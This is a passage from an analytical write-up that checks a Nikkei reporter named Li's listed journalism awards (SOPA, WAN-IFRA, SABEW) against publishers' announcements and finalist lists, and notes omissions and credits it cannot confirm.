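Timing makes this harder. In August 2020, SOPA honoured the scoops about companies leaving China, which had come out the year before. A company can seriously consider moving its factories one year and drop the plan the next, so a report can be accurate even if the move never happens. Similarly, the gas article was a well-informed warning about a shortage that the biggest chipmakers avoided.

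The prizes are also weak evidence of the quality of Li's routine news reports, because publishers usually enter their strongest work and SOPA charges entry fees. Checking an average week of her short articles about orders and factory plans would be a better test of accuracy.

### Mistakes and gaps in Li's list of awards

Li's profile and the Hinrich Foundation's version both list the 2022 silver but leave out the 2021 gold medal, her highest award from WAN-IFRA. A shared source would explain the omission.

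Nikkei's 2021 announcement confirms the gold award, giving the feature's title and listing Li's name first. The gold is separate from the silver, not the same award under the wrong year, because *Nikkei Asia wins five prizes at WAN-IFRA Asia awards* (Peel, 2022) describes the silver as a prize for a different article. The profile includes honorable mentions, so leaving out the gold was probably an oversight.

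The National Press Foundation's version, unlike the Hinrich Foundation's, also lists Li as a finalist for the 2019 SOPA scoop award. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2019) lists three entries in that group, two of them from Nikkei. "A milestone in China's chipmaking plan" won. Cheng and Michelle Chan collected the prize in Hong Kong, according to a photo caption in Obe (2019), *Nikkei Asian Review wins 3 top prizes at SOPA awards*. The other Nikkei entry, "The downturn in Asia's iPhone economy", received neither the award nor the honorable mention.

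The iPhone entry is very likely the one in Li's profile, because it fits her beat and she had joined Nikkei early enough to work on it. SOPA's list of finalists doesn't include reporters' names, so her credit is unconfirmed. If she did work on it, Li lost to an entry for which Cheng collected the prize, a year before they won the same award together.

Both versions of the profile list honorable mentions for Li in SABEW's 2021 awards, for technology reporting and feature writing. Nikkei's announcement confirms that the publication received two that year, both for work on the chip industry. The judges called one entry, an article on competition between the United States and China, a "highly readable tour de force". The other entry was a series, "chips in a changing world", on how a factory shutdown in Malaysia or Vietnam could delay an international supply chain.

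The number and subjects fit Li's claim, but the announcement doesn't give the category or reporters for either honorable mention. The US-China article may be the one that won the WAN-IFRA silver. The series could easily have had other authors besides Cheng and Li. Cheng's profile omits the honorable mentions, but that is little reason to doubt Li's claim, because it also omits both WAN-IFRA medals.
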